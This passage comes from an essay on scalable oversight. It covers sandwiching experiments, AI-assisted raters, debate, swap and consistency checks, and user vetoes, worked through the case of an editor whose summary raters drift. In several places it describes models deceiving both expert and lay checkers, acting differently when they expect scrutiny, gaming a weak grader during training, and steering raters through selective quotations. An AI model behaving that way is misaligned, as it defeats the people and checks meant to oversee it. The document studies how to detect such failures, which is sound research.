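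Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but stayed significantly below the 75% they would have reached by copying the model. Each participant had one question that the model had previously got wrong. Participants answered 72 of these 192 questions correctly (38%), compared with about 82% of the other questions. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model argued for the right answer this time. In another 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several lines of questioning, or both. If a model's false claims were consistent with each other, participants would have no contradictions to find.

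The arguments for both sides made no significant difference to overall accuracy. In an exploratory analysis, though, they helped on the questions where the model was wrong. The editor most needs help on those questions, so the idea may deserve a larger trial.

The second study gave people more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they stated a first opinion, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and searched the web for about 20 minutes. Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 wrote to help them check its answer.

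People given a list of suggested questions scored 73% and people without one scored 74%, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4's own answers were correct 75% of the time. Among the first 67 participants, those with the list did significantly worse. Recchia and colleagues then changed the instructions and added a bonus of $15 for each correct answer, and the disadvantage disappeared among the remaining 39. The quality of the lists may partly explain why they didn't help, since experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a layperson to useful information.

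Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong, and the bonus did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A participant who found support for one claim in the model's reasoning may have taken it as support for the conclusion. Recchia's team expects the same problem wherever evaluators know, or can guess, what the model has claimed. The editor's raters see the recommendation before they decide, so extra checking time might only make them more confident in it.

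Ten more people did the research without seeing any AI answer, and they also averaged 73%. Two of them, at 90% and 88%, beat all 106 participants in the main study, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The researchers did not assign people to this group at random, and with only ten people the true average could easily be eight points higher or lower. Still, the result raises doubt about whether the task suits sandwiching, which requires a model that outperforms the non-experts, because laypeople with a search engine may do about as well as this model.

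In the version published in 2026 as *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues limit their null results to the simple methods they tested and say the results reveal little about the promise of other methods. Given these studies, the editor's developers should compare assisted raters both with unassisted raters and with a rule of adopting every recommendation. If assisted raters can't beat that rule, any bias in the recommendations will probably carry over into their verdicts.

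### Models in place of people

Experiments with people are slow because each judgment can take tens of minutes and a method usually needs several revisions. If a weaker model stands in for the non-expert, researchers can try out an idea in hours. But the two models need different aims, which is difficult to arrange. If they differ only in capability, the weak model does best by copying the strong one's answers, and researchers learn nothing about supervision. A debate in which one side must defend a false answer creates a conflict, but the trial with nuclear fusion questions showed that AI judges do not always respond to debates as people do.

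*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) used models for nearly every role. A language model wrote a detailed requirements document for each of a set of real websites, to represent what a user wanted. A second model played a user who had this document in mind but opened with a vague request, such as for a site to share recipes. The system under test then asked questions, which the user could answer by choosing or ranking options or by saying "don't care" or "don't know", and it adapted later questions to the replies. Finally, the system wrote its own requirements document, and a third model counted how many of the original requirements that document met.

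On 37 cases, GPT-5 met 67% of the requirements after this questioning, compared with 50% after an ordinary conversation. The gain was smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (62% versus 57%) and larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro (55% versus 36%). One hired non-expert then worked through 10 cases, and the match improved as the questioning went on.

The study is unusually relevant to drift because its reference is a user's wishes rather than a correct answer. But the simulated user consulted a fixed document throughout, so this design cannot show whether a real user might come to want an option because the system offered it. Zhou and colleagues warn that the system may amplify an early misunderstanding and settle on the wrong goal.

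Other researchers use an AI model in place of the human expert. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to write short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert critic. In a second setting, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for alignment experiments and Claude Opus 4.5 judged them. The expert was too expensive to grade everything, so a grader no stronger than the model being trained did most of the grading.

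Training on the weak grader's scores alone recovered 8% of the performance gap for stories and 39% for plans, measured against training on the expert's scores throughout. When Ye and Benton repeatedly retrained the grader on the expert's written comments, they recovered the whole gap with a third as many expert judgments for stories and a tenth as many for plans. A grader that learned only from the expert's scores did less well. Unlike in Cotra's design, the expert helps during training as well as at the end, so the experiment shows how much a small amount of expert help can achieve, rather than what non-experts can do without expert help.

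It also measures agreement with Claude's taste in stories. Whether a model can stand in for human experts depends on the subject. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, a 2026 paper on evaluating answers in fields such as health and geopolitics, found that a leading model agreed with the expert consensus far less than a system calibrated to the experts' judgments did. Rewriting the prompt did not close the gap. The paper adds that two models may both call an answer balanced when a specialist would not.

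### Expert truth and the user's intention

The choice of expert matters when scoring summaries, though it doesn't on MMLU, where each exam question has the same right answer for everyone. If the developers recruit a specialist in the subject of each report, the specialists will notice a misread table, but they may also want every qualification included when the editor would rather have half a page.

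If the specialists value completeness as the assistant does, the raters' changed standard makes them agree with the specialists on the 400 verdicts a month that depart from the editor's wishes. Accuracy measured against the specialists' verdicts then rises by 4 points, and the developers conclude that the assistant is working well, although accuracy by the editor's standard has fallen by 4 points.

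Bowman and colleagues require experts to have the necessary skills and to make a good-faith effort to supervise the model. A hydrologist could meet both requirements without knowing how much the editor dislikes long summaries. Critics of sandwiching argue more broadly that people largely agree on what good medical advice is, so success in that area is weak evidence that sandwiching would work on questions where people disagree about what a good answer is.

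Defenders accept the limit but think the method is still worth using. Getting a model to apply what it knows when its supervisors know less is hard even where everyone agrees on the goal, and the problem is easier to study in those cases. For the editor, the developers can also brief the experts on her standard and have her review some of their verdicts, which works for preferences she can put into words. But a specialist told to keep summaries short must still decide which omissions are worth a shorter text, and the changed standard causes harm in those decisions.

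### Whether experts can be fooled

The experts' verdicts may also be factually wrong. The experienced teachers in the EduPanel study objected to fewer than half of the planted errors, and experts in other fields have missed flaws in long answers. Bowkis and colleagues note that most proposals for supervising advanced AI assume that one person can judge each part of a task clearly and correctly, although experts disagree on some research questions.

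Disagreement among experts limits what an experiment can measure. If two experts give different verdicts on 20 of 100 summaries, one of them is wrong on each of those 20, so their average error rate is at least 10%. A difference of a few percentage points between two groups of raters may then reflect which expert did the scoring.

The usual reply is that the experts only need to be harder to fool than the non-experts. If an assistant learns to write critiques that are persuasive but inaccurate, non-experts may accept them for some time before experts do, and during that time the experts can expose the method that produced them. Experts can also take longer and judge without reading the assistant's arguments, and neither advantage depends on intelligence. Where the task allows it, researchers can plant flaws to check the experts too.

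This reply holds only if the model isn't capable enough to deceive both groups and doesn't behave differently because it expects the experts to check. Researchers also must not try too many methods on the same experts, because a useless method will eventually look good by luck, as with repeated spot checks. A method that passes many rounds of the outer loop therefore needs a final trial on new cases, preferably with new experts.

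### The user as her own expert

Bowman and colleagues' second task, QuALITY, suggests a way to avoid substituting an expert's standard for the user's intention. Its reference answers came from ordinary readers with no time limit, so the "experts" differed from the non-experts only in how much time they had. Similarly, the editor can't read the sources of all 10,000 summaries, but she can read some of them carefully and use her own judgments as the reference.

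The developers first collect an assisted and an unassisted verdict on each summary in the sample. The editor reads the source only for summaries on which the two verdicts differ, because the others don't help determine which kind of verdict is more accurate. She takes as long as she needs and sees neither the raters' verdicts nor anything from the assistant. The developers then use McNemar's test to compare the number of cases in which only the unassisted verdict was right with the number in which only the assisted verdict was right.

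If the assisted verdict is right in half of the random disagreements, the proportions under general leniency are the same as in the spot check. The assisted verdict is wrong in 10 of every 100 summaries and the unassisted verdict in 5 of every 100. The developers therefore again need 470 summaries, but the editor must judge only about 70 of them.

| Test drift | Summaries with two verdicts from raters | Summaries the editor judges | Detected? |
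|---|---|---|---|
| General leniency | 470 | about 70 | Yes |
| Hard-case leniency | 155, all hard | about 31 | Yes |
| Changed standard | 685 | about 96 | Yes |
| Moved reference | Any number | Only disagreements | No |

For hard-case leniency, the sample is the same as for slow judgments, but each disagreement takes the editor three hours, so the 31 disagreements take her 93 hours instead of 465. The improvement is greatest for the changed standard, because the developers no longer have to guess that length is involved. The editor applies her own standard and finds the assisted verdict wrong in about 9 of 14 disagreements. These figures all assume the low rate of random disagreement, and using separate groups of raters would raise them.

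Under the moved reference, the assisted and unassisted verdicts share the same errors, so she never sees those summaries. To find them, she has to judge a random sample that includes summaries on which the raters agree. If her verdicts differ from theirs by chance as often as the raters' own verdicts differ from each other, and she records when length was the reason, about 685 judgments would show the lean. The drift affects easy summaries as much as hard ones, so she could judge only easy ones, but that would still take about 170 hours at 15 minutes each. The check also works only if her own standard has stayed the same.

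This test can show an improvement even when the assistant introduces drift. On hard summaries, an assistant might correct 12 verdicts in 100 and wrongly turn 10 others into acceptances. The raters would be more accurate overall, but the summarising model could still learn their leniency. The developers should therefore also check whether the assisted raters' errors are mostly wrong acceptances.

Time may not be enough either, because the editor might spend an afternoon on a technical appendix and still not understand it. A specialist could explain what it contains. Like the raters' assistant, he would choose which facts to tell her, but he could answer her questions and would leave her to decide whether the summary needs the material.

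### A test before use

Sandwiching tests a procedure before anyone relies on it. In *Testbed evals*, Joshua Clymer compares such tests to wind tunnels, where engineers try out parts of a rocket without launching it. He argues that the tests measure how well developers' tools work on problems that people can grade, which is easier than measuring how safe a particular AI system is. He also recommends varied test problems, since nobody knows in advance which features of the real problem will matter.

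A sandwiching experiment tests raters at one point in time and does not monitor their later work. If the editor's raters pass in March, the result applies to the version of the assistant they used then, the reports they read that month and the habits they had formed by then. It doesn't cover a new version in June, or raters who have since stopped opening the source because the assistant is usually right.

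Training can also make outputs worse after first improving them. In Ye and Benton's experiments, training on the weak grader's scores initially raised the expert's scores. Within a few hundred steps, the expert's scores began to fall while the grader's kept rising, and the turning point varied from run to run. An early comparison with the expert would have missed this decline. In one set of experiments, they collected about 100 new expert judgments at every check and stopped training when the expert's scores dropped. These checks and the selection of better graders used most of their expert judgments.

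## Requiring consistency between levels of assistance

The editor's developers can't run a sandwiching experiment every month, but they can compare verdicts that ought to agree. If two raters with different amounts of help judge the same summary, and one accepts it while the other rejects it, at least one of them is wrong. The developers can detect this without an expert or an answer key, even when the summary is hard to judge. But they need rules about which verdicts ought to agree, since help is supposed to change some verdicts.

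### Six levels and four requirements

An assistant can do a little of the judging or nearly all of it.

| Level of assistance | What the editor's rater sees |
|---|---|
| None | The summary and the source report |
| Search results | Also passages in the report that match the summary's claims |
| Selected evidence | Also the few passages the assistant considers most relevant, quoted word for word |
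| Reasoning | Also an explanation of what those passages show about each claim |
| Recommended verdict | Also "accept" or "reject" |
| Stated confidence | Also how likely the verdict is to be right, such as 65% |

Developers can skip levels, for example by showing only a recommended verdict. A rater given search results still decides which passages matter, while a rater given selected evidence mostly weighs what the assistant picked. The assistant can therefore influence the rater's verdict through the evidence it selects, even when it doesn't recommend a verdict.

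Four requirements say how verdicts at these levels should relate to each other.

| Requirement | What it demands | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Where a lower level is enough to judge a case reliably, a higher level leads to the same verdict | Lean between the two levels on easy cases |
| Checkable reversals | Where more help changes a verdict, the change rests on evidence that a rater with less help can check and accept | Share of reversals that such a rater accepts |
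| Independence | The verdict does not depend on which assistant speaks, or in what order | Share of verdicts that change after a swap, beyond random disagreement |
| Coherence | Verdicts on related cases obey logic | Share of related sets of verdicts that break a rule |

### Agreement and checkable reversals

The closest published idea to the agreement requirement comes from alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, he asks whether a model that learns to answer honestly where people can check will also do so where they can't. In his example, a model understands French, while its supervisors can look up grammar and word meanings but can't judge the tone of a sentence. He suggests training the model on correct answers about grammar and meaning, and adding coherence conditions for tone. For instance, a claimed tone should fit the literal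 meaning, and the model should describe the same construction consistently in different contexts.

Christiano likened this to *amplification*, his proposal that people use the AI they are training as an assistant, so that they can supervise it better as it improves. But his conditions apply to a model's answers. No published work appears to propose or test requiring agreement between the judgments people make with more and less help.

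On easy summaries, the test is a spot check between two levels, and 470 pairs are enough to detect general leniency, as before. The developers should compare the top level directly with the bottom one, not just neighbouring levels, because small leans can add up across steps while each looks harmless. If each of the five steps from no help to stated confidence adds a lean of 1 in 100, detecting one of them with 80% power takes about 8,600 pairs.

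Agreement on easy cases can't show whether judgments are too lenient on hard ones, so reversals of judgment on the hard cases need to be checkable. A participant in the discussion of Christiano's post explained that a conflict with known facts shows that an answer is wrong, but a wrong answer may still fit all of them. In amplification, people would also check that the answers to smaller questions justify the conclusion.

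Suppose a rater with search results rejects a summary because its figure of 21% looks wrong, and a rater with full assistance accepts it. The assistant would have to quote the appendix table that contains the 21%, and the first rater would have to look up the table and agree that it answers the objection. Acceptances are harder to justify than rejections, because one flaw is enough to reject a summary but no quotation can show that it has none. Hard-case leniency also consists entirely of wrong acceptances. A rater who rejects with little help should therefore say why, so that the assistant has something specific to answer.

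He may still misjudge how much a passage matters, even after confirming that it is genuine. Bowkis and colleagues warn that in safety research, one such mistake about an experiment could invalidate any overall assessment that cites that experiment.

Amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling share the idea that people should check the pieces of an argument. Nobody appears to have published this idea as a rule for reversals between levels of assistance, or measured how often less assisted raters accept the evidence for a reversal.

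### A fact-checking experiment with ten conditions

The most informative comparison of levels comes from Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity*, in which Jain, Bridgers and colleagues had people judge whether sentences written by the AI model Gemini were accurate. They took 1,918 sentences from answers to real users' questions and treated the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers as correct.

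Their assistant was a version of Gemini trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, select quotations, explain what they showed and give a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. The assistant's confidence was the share of valid runs that gave that verdict.

In the first wave, 475 people judged the sentences without help. They were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote, compared with 87.7% for the AI. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Using the human majority for these sentences and the AI for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, a significant gain, though the researchers had chosen the 62% threshold using the same data.

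The second wave tested whether help improved people's judgments on the sentences that were difficult for the AI. Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people, each worked under a different condition. One had no assistance, one saw search results, and one saw search results with selected evidence. Six saw various combinations that included reasoning, verdicts or confidence. The last saw two full write-ups, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. Participants judged 611 sentences, but the main results cover the same 280.

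| What people saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | No significant change | No significant change | 68.7% |
| Search results and selected evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |
| Two opposing write-ups | No significant change | No significant change | 64.9% |

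The 45% follows from the other figures in its row. Selected evidence helped people where the AI was right and did no detectable harm where it was wrong. Adding reasoning and verdicts helped more where the AI was right, but where it was wrong, people did much worse than they did alone. Adding the AI's confidence as well did not prevent this over-reliance, and showing a verdict with only its confidence also caused some. Neither a verdict alone nor reasoning without a verdict caused significant over-reliance.

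The harm from the fuller assistance (p < 0.001) is better established than the overall benefit from evidence (p = 0.023), which would not be significant after a strict correction for nine comparisons with the unassisted group. In a follow-up, 264 people given selected evidence reached 84.5% accuracy by majority vote on the 280 sentences, and combining their verdicts with the AI's raised accuracy on the full set to 91.3%. Practice may explain some of that, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a third wave with more practised raters, the evidence no longer helped.

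A bonus for accuracy did not solve the problem either. Some groups could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their verdicts right. On the sentences that the AI got wrong, unassisted people with this bonus were correct 67.1% of the time, compared with 61.4% without it. People who saw evidence, reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse on those sentences than unassisted people with the same bonus.

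These results also show what developers could learn by comparing levels of assistance without an answer key. By a rough calculation, people who saw selected evidence agreed with the AI's verdict on 62% of the 280 sentences, and people who also saw its reasoning and verdicts agreed on 74%. Developers could observe this 12-point rise directly, but they would need the correct answers to learn that only about 4 points were improvements and the other 8 were new mistakes.

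For the editor, showing raters only quotations selected by the assistant seems a sensible lower level of assistance for hard summaries, where unassisted verdicts are a poor reference. If these raters reject a summary and raters who see the recommendation accept it, the developers should find out why. But the two groups may share a bias because the assistant chose the quotations. The assistant can change what raters value before it gives any reasons, either by never quoting passages the editor would happily omit or by quoting little else.

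### A critic beside the proposer

The opposing write-ups in the DeepMind experiment neither helped nor hurt people. The researchers had not trained their model to argue both sides, and participants had to read twice as much text as in any other condition, so some may have ignored it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a different arrangement, with AI models as judges.

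A strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The judge saw the solution alone, the solution with the proposer's defence, or a debate in which a critic also gave an opinion. The critic could agree or disagree, so neither model had to defend a position it considered false. In a shorter version of the debate, the judge saw only the solution and the critic's first statement.

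Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. A judge that approves everything does badly on this measure even if most solutions are correct. Compared with the one-sided defence, debate raised the score by 14 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and made no significant difference for the other two. The table shows results for one of the pairs that improved, on 976 programming problems, with the usual judge and a stronger one.

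| What the judge saw | Usual judge | Stronger judge |
|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 0.661 | 0.801 |
| Solution and the proposer's defence | 0.692 | 0.805 |
| Solution and the critic's first statement | 0.846 | 0.847 |
| Full debate | 0.833 | 0.837 |

The critic's first statement provided the whole benefit of debate. Replacing the critic with a second proposer that defended its own solution produced no significant gain with one pair of models and a significant loss with another. The advantage of debate also depended on the judge's instructions. With a simpler prompt, the usual judge did better on one-sided material, and the advantage fell from 14 points to 7.

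A one-sided defence made judges more likely to approve both right and wrong solutions, which resembles general leniency. In the three pairs that improved, debate lowered judges' approval rate for wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points. Approving a wrong solution is the error most like the editor's problem.

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. In the two pairs that did not improve, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when a critic was present. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, one of these judges had done its own verification in 82% after a one-sided defence but only 31% after a debate, although its score barely changed. Comparing only the verdicts would not have revealed this drop,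 so the editor's developers should also record whether raters open the source.

The evidence comes from only five pairs of models, with no human judges, on tasks whose answers a program could check. The editor could try one independent critique beside the usual recommendation with little effort, provided that the second model is good at finding flaws in summaries.

### Swapping the assistants

Developers can test the independence requirement in a similar way. Suppose they add a second assistant, B, alongside the usual one, A. For each of 200 hard summaries, A argues for accepting it and B for rejecting it, and then they switch sides. Different raters judge the two versions, and the developers randomise which argument comes first.

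If hard-case leniency arises because A puts the case against a summary too weakly, raters wrongly accept 10 in 100 summaries when A argues for rejection, but not when B does. About 20 of the 200 verdicts then depend on the assistant. With random disagreement of 5 in 100 in each direction, the developers can expect 30 summaries that raters accept only when A argues against them, and 10 that they accept only when B does. McNemar's statistic is

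(30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 10,

well above the threshold of 3.84. The test has a power of about 89%, or 74% if using different raters doubles the random disagreement.

The *swap test* fails if both assistants have the same bias. Two copies of one model would probably word their objections equally mildly, so raters would wrongly accept the same 20 summaries in both versions. Only the random disagreements would remain, 10 in each direction. If B shares the bias on half of the 20, the expected statistic is 3.3 and the power falls to 45%. Choosing B from another company helps only if its errors are different, but in the experiment on labelling conversations about vaccines, GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other more than with people.

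Leniency may also come from the raters' own habits. If they accept a summary whenever they can't decide between two arguments, it makes no difference which assistant argues which side. A change in the raters' standard could also go undetected. If one assistant praises a summary for its coverage, the other lists its omissions, and neither mentions length, raters learn from both to care about completeness.

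A verdict that depends on the assistant isn't necessarily evidence of drift. In the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, the judges who benefited from a critic scored within 3 points of the critic, so a worse critic would have led them to worse verdicts. The developers should use two assistants of about equal ability, and have someone with enough time judge the 40 or so summaries on which the verdicts differ. At three hours each, that takes about 120 hours.

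No published experiment appears to have swapped assistants in this way with human raters. The opposing write-ups at DeepMind come closest, but the same model wrote both. Researchers have done much more work on how the order of two answers affects AI judges. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had models compare every pair of six answers to each of 650 questions, in both orders, and counted how often a model's preference changed when the order was swapped. When all six answers came from the same model, and so were of similar quality, even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of cases.

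Human judges did no better, and on complex tasks they were inconsistent on about a third of the pairs. A swap test with the editor's raters therefore needs a baseline in which different raters judge the same version of a summary.

### Verdicts that obey logic

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, set out the general form of the coherence requirement. They looked for relations P between inputs that guarantee a relation Q between the true answers, even when nobody knows those answers. A model f is consistent if, for all inputs,

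P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

For example, a team must survive the group stage to win the World Cup, so a forecaster who gives it a 50% chance of winning must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If the forecasts break this rule, at least one is wrong, though we can't tell which from the rule alone.

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any person. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling doesn't change who should win. Yet the program's evaluations of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, for about 180 of 200,000 such positions (0.09%). GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, but the total was off by more than 20 points in 10.9% of cases. GPT-3.5 decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 criminal suspects. In 78 cases, it refused bail but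 would have granted it if the suspect's record had been worse.

The editor's developers could adapt the bail test. They would take summaries that raters had rejected, add a factual error to each, and give the altered summaries to other raters. Any acceptance would conflict with the earlier rejection. Since raters also disagree at random, the developers should compare how often these conflicts occur with and without the assistant.

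They could also shorten accepted summaries by removing a sentence that the editor says she doesn't need. Raters should still accept these summaries by her standard, but under the changed standard some would reject them as incomplete. This check can reveal the changed standard, and even the moved reference, because the rule comes from the editor rather than the raters' unassisted verdicts. As with padded summaries, though, somebody has to suspect that length is the problem.

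If raters compare summaries in pairs, their choices should be *transitive*. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. A cycle is a problem for training too, because a reward model of the Bradley–Terry kind gives each summary one number, and no three numbers can each be larger than the next in a circle. *TrustJudge* (2025) measures violations by the share of groups of k answers that contain one:

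NTRₖ = Vₖ / C(n, k).

Here Vₖ is the number of groups with a violation and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The count includes inconsistent ties, where a judge rates A equal to B and B equal to C but not A equal to C. Larger groups are harder to order consistently, so developers should only compare rates for groups of the same size, as the similar measure in *Aligning with Logic* (2024) allows.

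In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), AI judges comparing long answers to questions violated transitivity at rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) warns that such violations can make rankings unstable, and recommends tournaments instead of comparisons with a single opponent.

These studies tested AI judges, and no comparable test of assisted human raters appears to exist. Perfect transitivity may also be the wrong target. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that human preferences can be intransitive, although it treats transitivity as generally desirable in a judge. If the editor's raters suddenly became much more consistent than people usually are, the developers should ask whether the raters were all following the assistant.

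### Consistent mistakes

A rater who accepts every summary meets all four requirements. His verdicts agree at every level, he has no reversals to justify, he ignores the assistants, and he never accepts a worse summary while rejecting a better one. A rater who always prefers the longer of two summaries nearly meets them too. Length ranks the summaries consistently, so his choices contain no cycles and don't depend on who argues for which summary. Detecting his bias would require a rule that came from the editor.

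The same problem arises in forecasting. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) uses ten logical checks and measures each violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. For example, a forecaster that gives both the Republicans and the Democrats a 60% chance of winning the same election loses money whichever party wins. But a forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes several of the checks, including the one on opposites, without having any information about the events.

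Consistency is still some evidence of accuracy. Across the forecasters in the study, violations of a rule about conditional probabilities had a correlation with forecasting error of 0.92 on questions from prediction markets and 0.71 on questions from news articles. For violations of the check on opposites, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so that check was not useful on the news questions. Paleka and colleagues add that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which explains part of the correlation.

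The main disagreement under Christiano's post is over whether enough checks could leave only honest answers. He thinks each added check eliminates more bad ways of answering, and that a model which stays coherent however people question it must have learned a lot about what they mean. His critic replied that complete honesty passes the checks, but so do a coherent way of answering that is often wrong and every level of inaccuracy in between. The critic gave Christiano's proposed experiments a more than 80% chance of failing. The critic's worry seems right for a drift in standards, because a preference for completeness is as coherent as a preference for brevity.

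### Penalties for disagreement

Training the assistant, or paying the raters, to avoid inconsistencies can remove the benefit of assistance along with the harm. In the sandwiching example, the assistant leads to 12 corrections and 10 wrong acceptances per 100 hard summaries, or 240 corrections and 200 new mistakes a month. A penalty strong enough to prevent every reversal would remove both, leaving the editor with 40 more wrong verdicts a month than without the penalty.

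Discarding the cases where the levels disagree has a similar drawback, because the reward model would then learn mainly from summaries that raters could have judged with little help. In the DeepMind experiment, requiring the verdicts of people with selected evidence to match those of unassisted people would have cancelled their gain of 6 points.

One way to keep the corrections is to allow only reversals whose evidence less assisted raters can check and accept. If they accept 10 of the 12 corrections and 3 of the 10 mistakes, accuracy rises by 7 points instead of 2. These acceptance rates are invented, and the real ones would depend on how well raters can check the evidence. The developers could estimate them by having the editor judge a random sample of accepted and refused reversals.

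Training for consistency may also improve consistency only on the checks developers use. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, large violations on opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but large differences between paraphrases of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to remove contradictions. It became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on others, and its forecasts did not reliably become more accurate. They suggest choosing checks at random, or having an adversary look for ones the model will fail.

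Feng and colleagues had AI judges write their own criteria before comparing answers, which reduced inconsistencies between the two orders of presentation by 16%. This could make the results worse for the editor, because a judge whose first criterion was "covers every section of the report" would apply the wrong standard more consistently.

An assistant trained to make the levels agree can also change the judgments at the lower level. If raters who see only the quotations keep rejecting summaries that the assistant recommends, it can remove the disagreement by learning to select quotations that make those summaries look acceptable. The quotations for the less assisted raters should therefore come from a separate search that the developers don't train for agreement.

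## Letting the user veto assisted conclusions

Raters may consistently apply a standard that the editor never chose. Only she can say whether she wants that standard, so she needs a way to refuse it. A veto lets her do so without anyone else's agreement, and its effect depends on what she can reject.

### Verdicts, standards and systems

The editor could veto a single verdict, a standard the raters have come to apply, or the finished system. The last column of the table covers *labels*, the verdicts developers have used as training data.

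| Object of the veto | What she sees | What she can reject | Labels already used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A verdict | One summary, with the raters' verdict and reason | That verdict | Developers correct one label |
| A standard | A sentence describing how raters decide, with examples | The rule, in every case | Developers rejudge or drop every label that depended on it |
| The finished system | A sample of what the trained model now writes | The release of this version | Labels stay as they are until someone finds the faulty ones |

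Correcting a label doesn't change a model that has already been trained on it. Even if developers refit the reward model, correcting one of 10,000 verdicts hardly changes it. Rejecting a standard can affect 400 verdicts, but the developers can find them only if the raters recorded their reasons. They must then refit the reward model and retrain the summarising model from an earlier version, because the current one has already learned to write long summaries. If the editor refuses the finished system, the developers can restore the previous version the same day, but training again on the same labels would reproduce the fault.

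It would be easier to hold new labels back for a few weeks, so that she can object before any model is trained on them. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, similarly argue that someone in scientific publishing should check an influential judgment before it affects a decision. Nobody can verify a reviewer's opinion of a paper's importance when that decision is due. A successful challenge could narrow the judgment, reduce its weight or remove it, and the record would keep both the judgment and the correction. They would also stop the person who writes a critique from turning it into a recommendation, whereas the editor's assistant does both. Their trial covered one paper and had four human supervisors, so it shows only that people can carry out the procedure.

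### The Last Judge and the power to override

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) discusses a veto over a finished system, a hypothetical and very powerful AI that would act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. In the paper's example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so giving Fred box A wouldn't give him what he wants.

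The designers might get this extrapolation wrong, so Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", someone tolerant and broad-minded who would look at the predicted outcome before the AI acted. The judge would return only one bit, 1 or 0, and so could stop the plan but not rewrite it.

Yudkowsky questioned whether the past should have a veto over the future. He suggested that most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and might have had doubts about abolition itself if it led to that. He expected even a good future to contain something that would horrify people today, so a conscientious judge could reject it by mistake. He left open whether his theory would require a Last Judge, and warned that one would be hard to set up safely.

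According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to understand its capacities and limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions), interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Article 26 obliges the organisation using the system to assign competent, trained staff with enough authority. Overseers can therefore veto a single verdict or the whole system, but nothing in the Article 14 list lets them reject a standard.

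Article 14 does not apply yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Until late 2027, according to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, only contracts can settle whether a human fallback is real. A tool that summarises reports would probably not count as high-risk even after that, so the editor should write her veto into the contract.

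### A right and a detector

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides human oversight into monitoring a system and intervening in it. A veto is a form of intervention that gives the user the final say when she and the raters disagree, even if she uses it only once a year. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) makes the general point that an overseer can intervene without taking part in every decision. Her right to veto doesn't depend on her being correct, since the summaries are for her. Yudkowsky took this view of dealings between people, saying that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it".

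Developers may also hope to use the user's vetoes to detect problems. This works only if she sees an affected case, notices the problem and acts on it. Her silence may mean that she approves of the verdicts, that she overlooked the problem or that she didn't read the summaries.

Treating silence as approval is especially risky when those approvals are used in training. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly approve an AI agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. They warn that training can then reinforce the effects of poor oversight. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, makes the related objection that laws letting people request human review of an automated decision put the burden on someone the decision has already harmed,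 who may not know about the right or have the means to use it.

### How often people override

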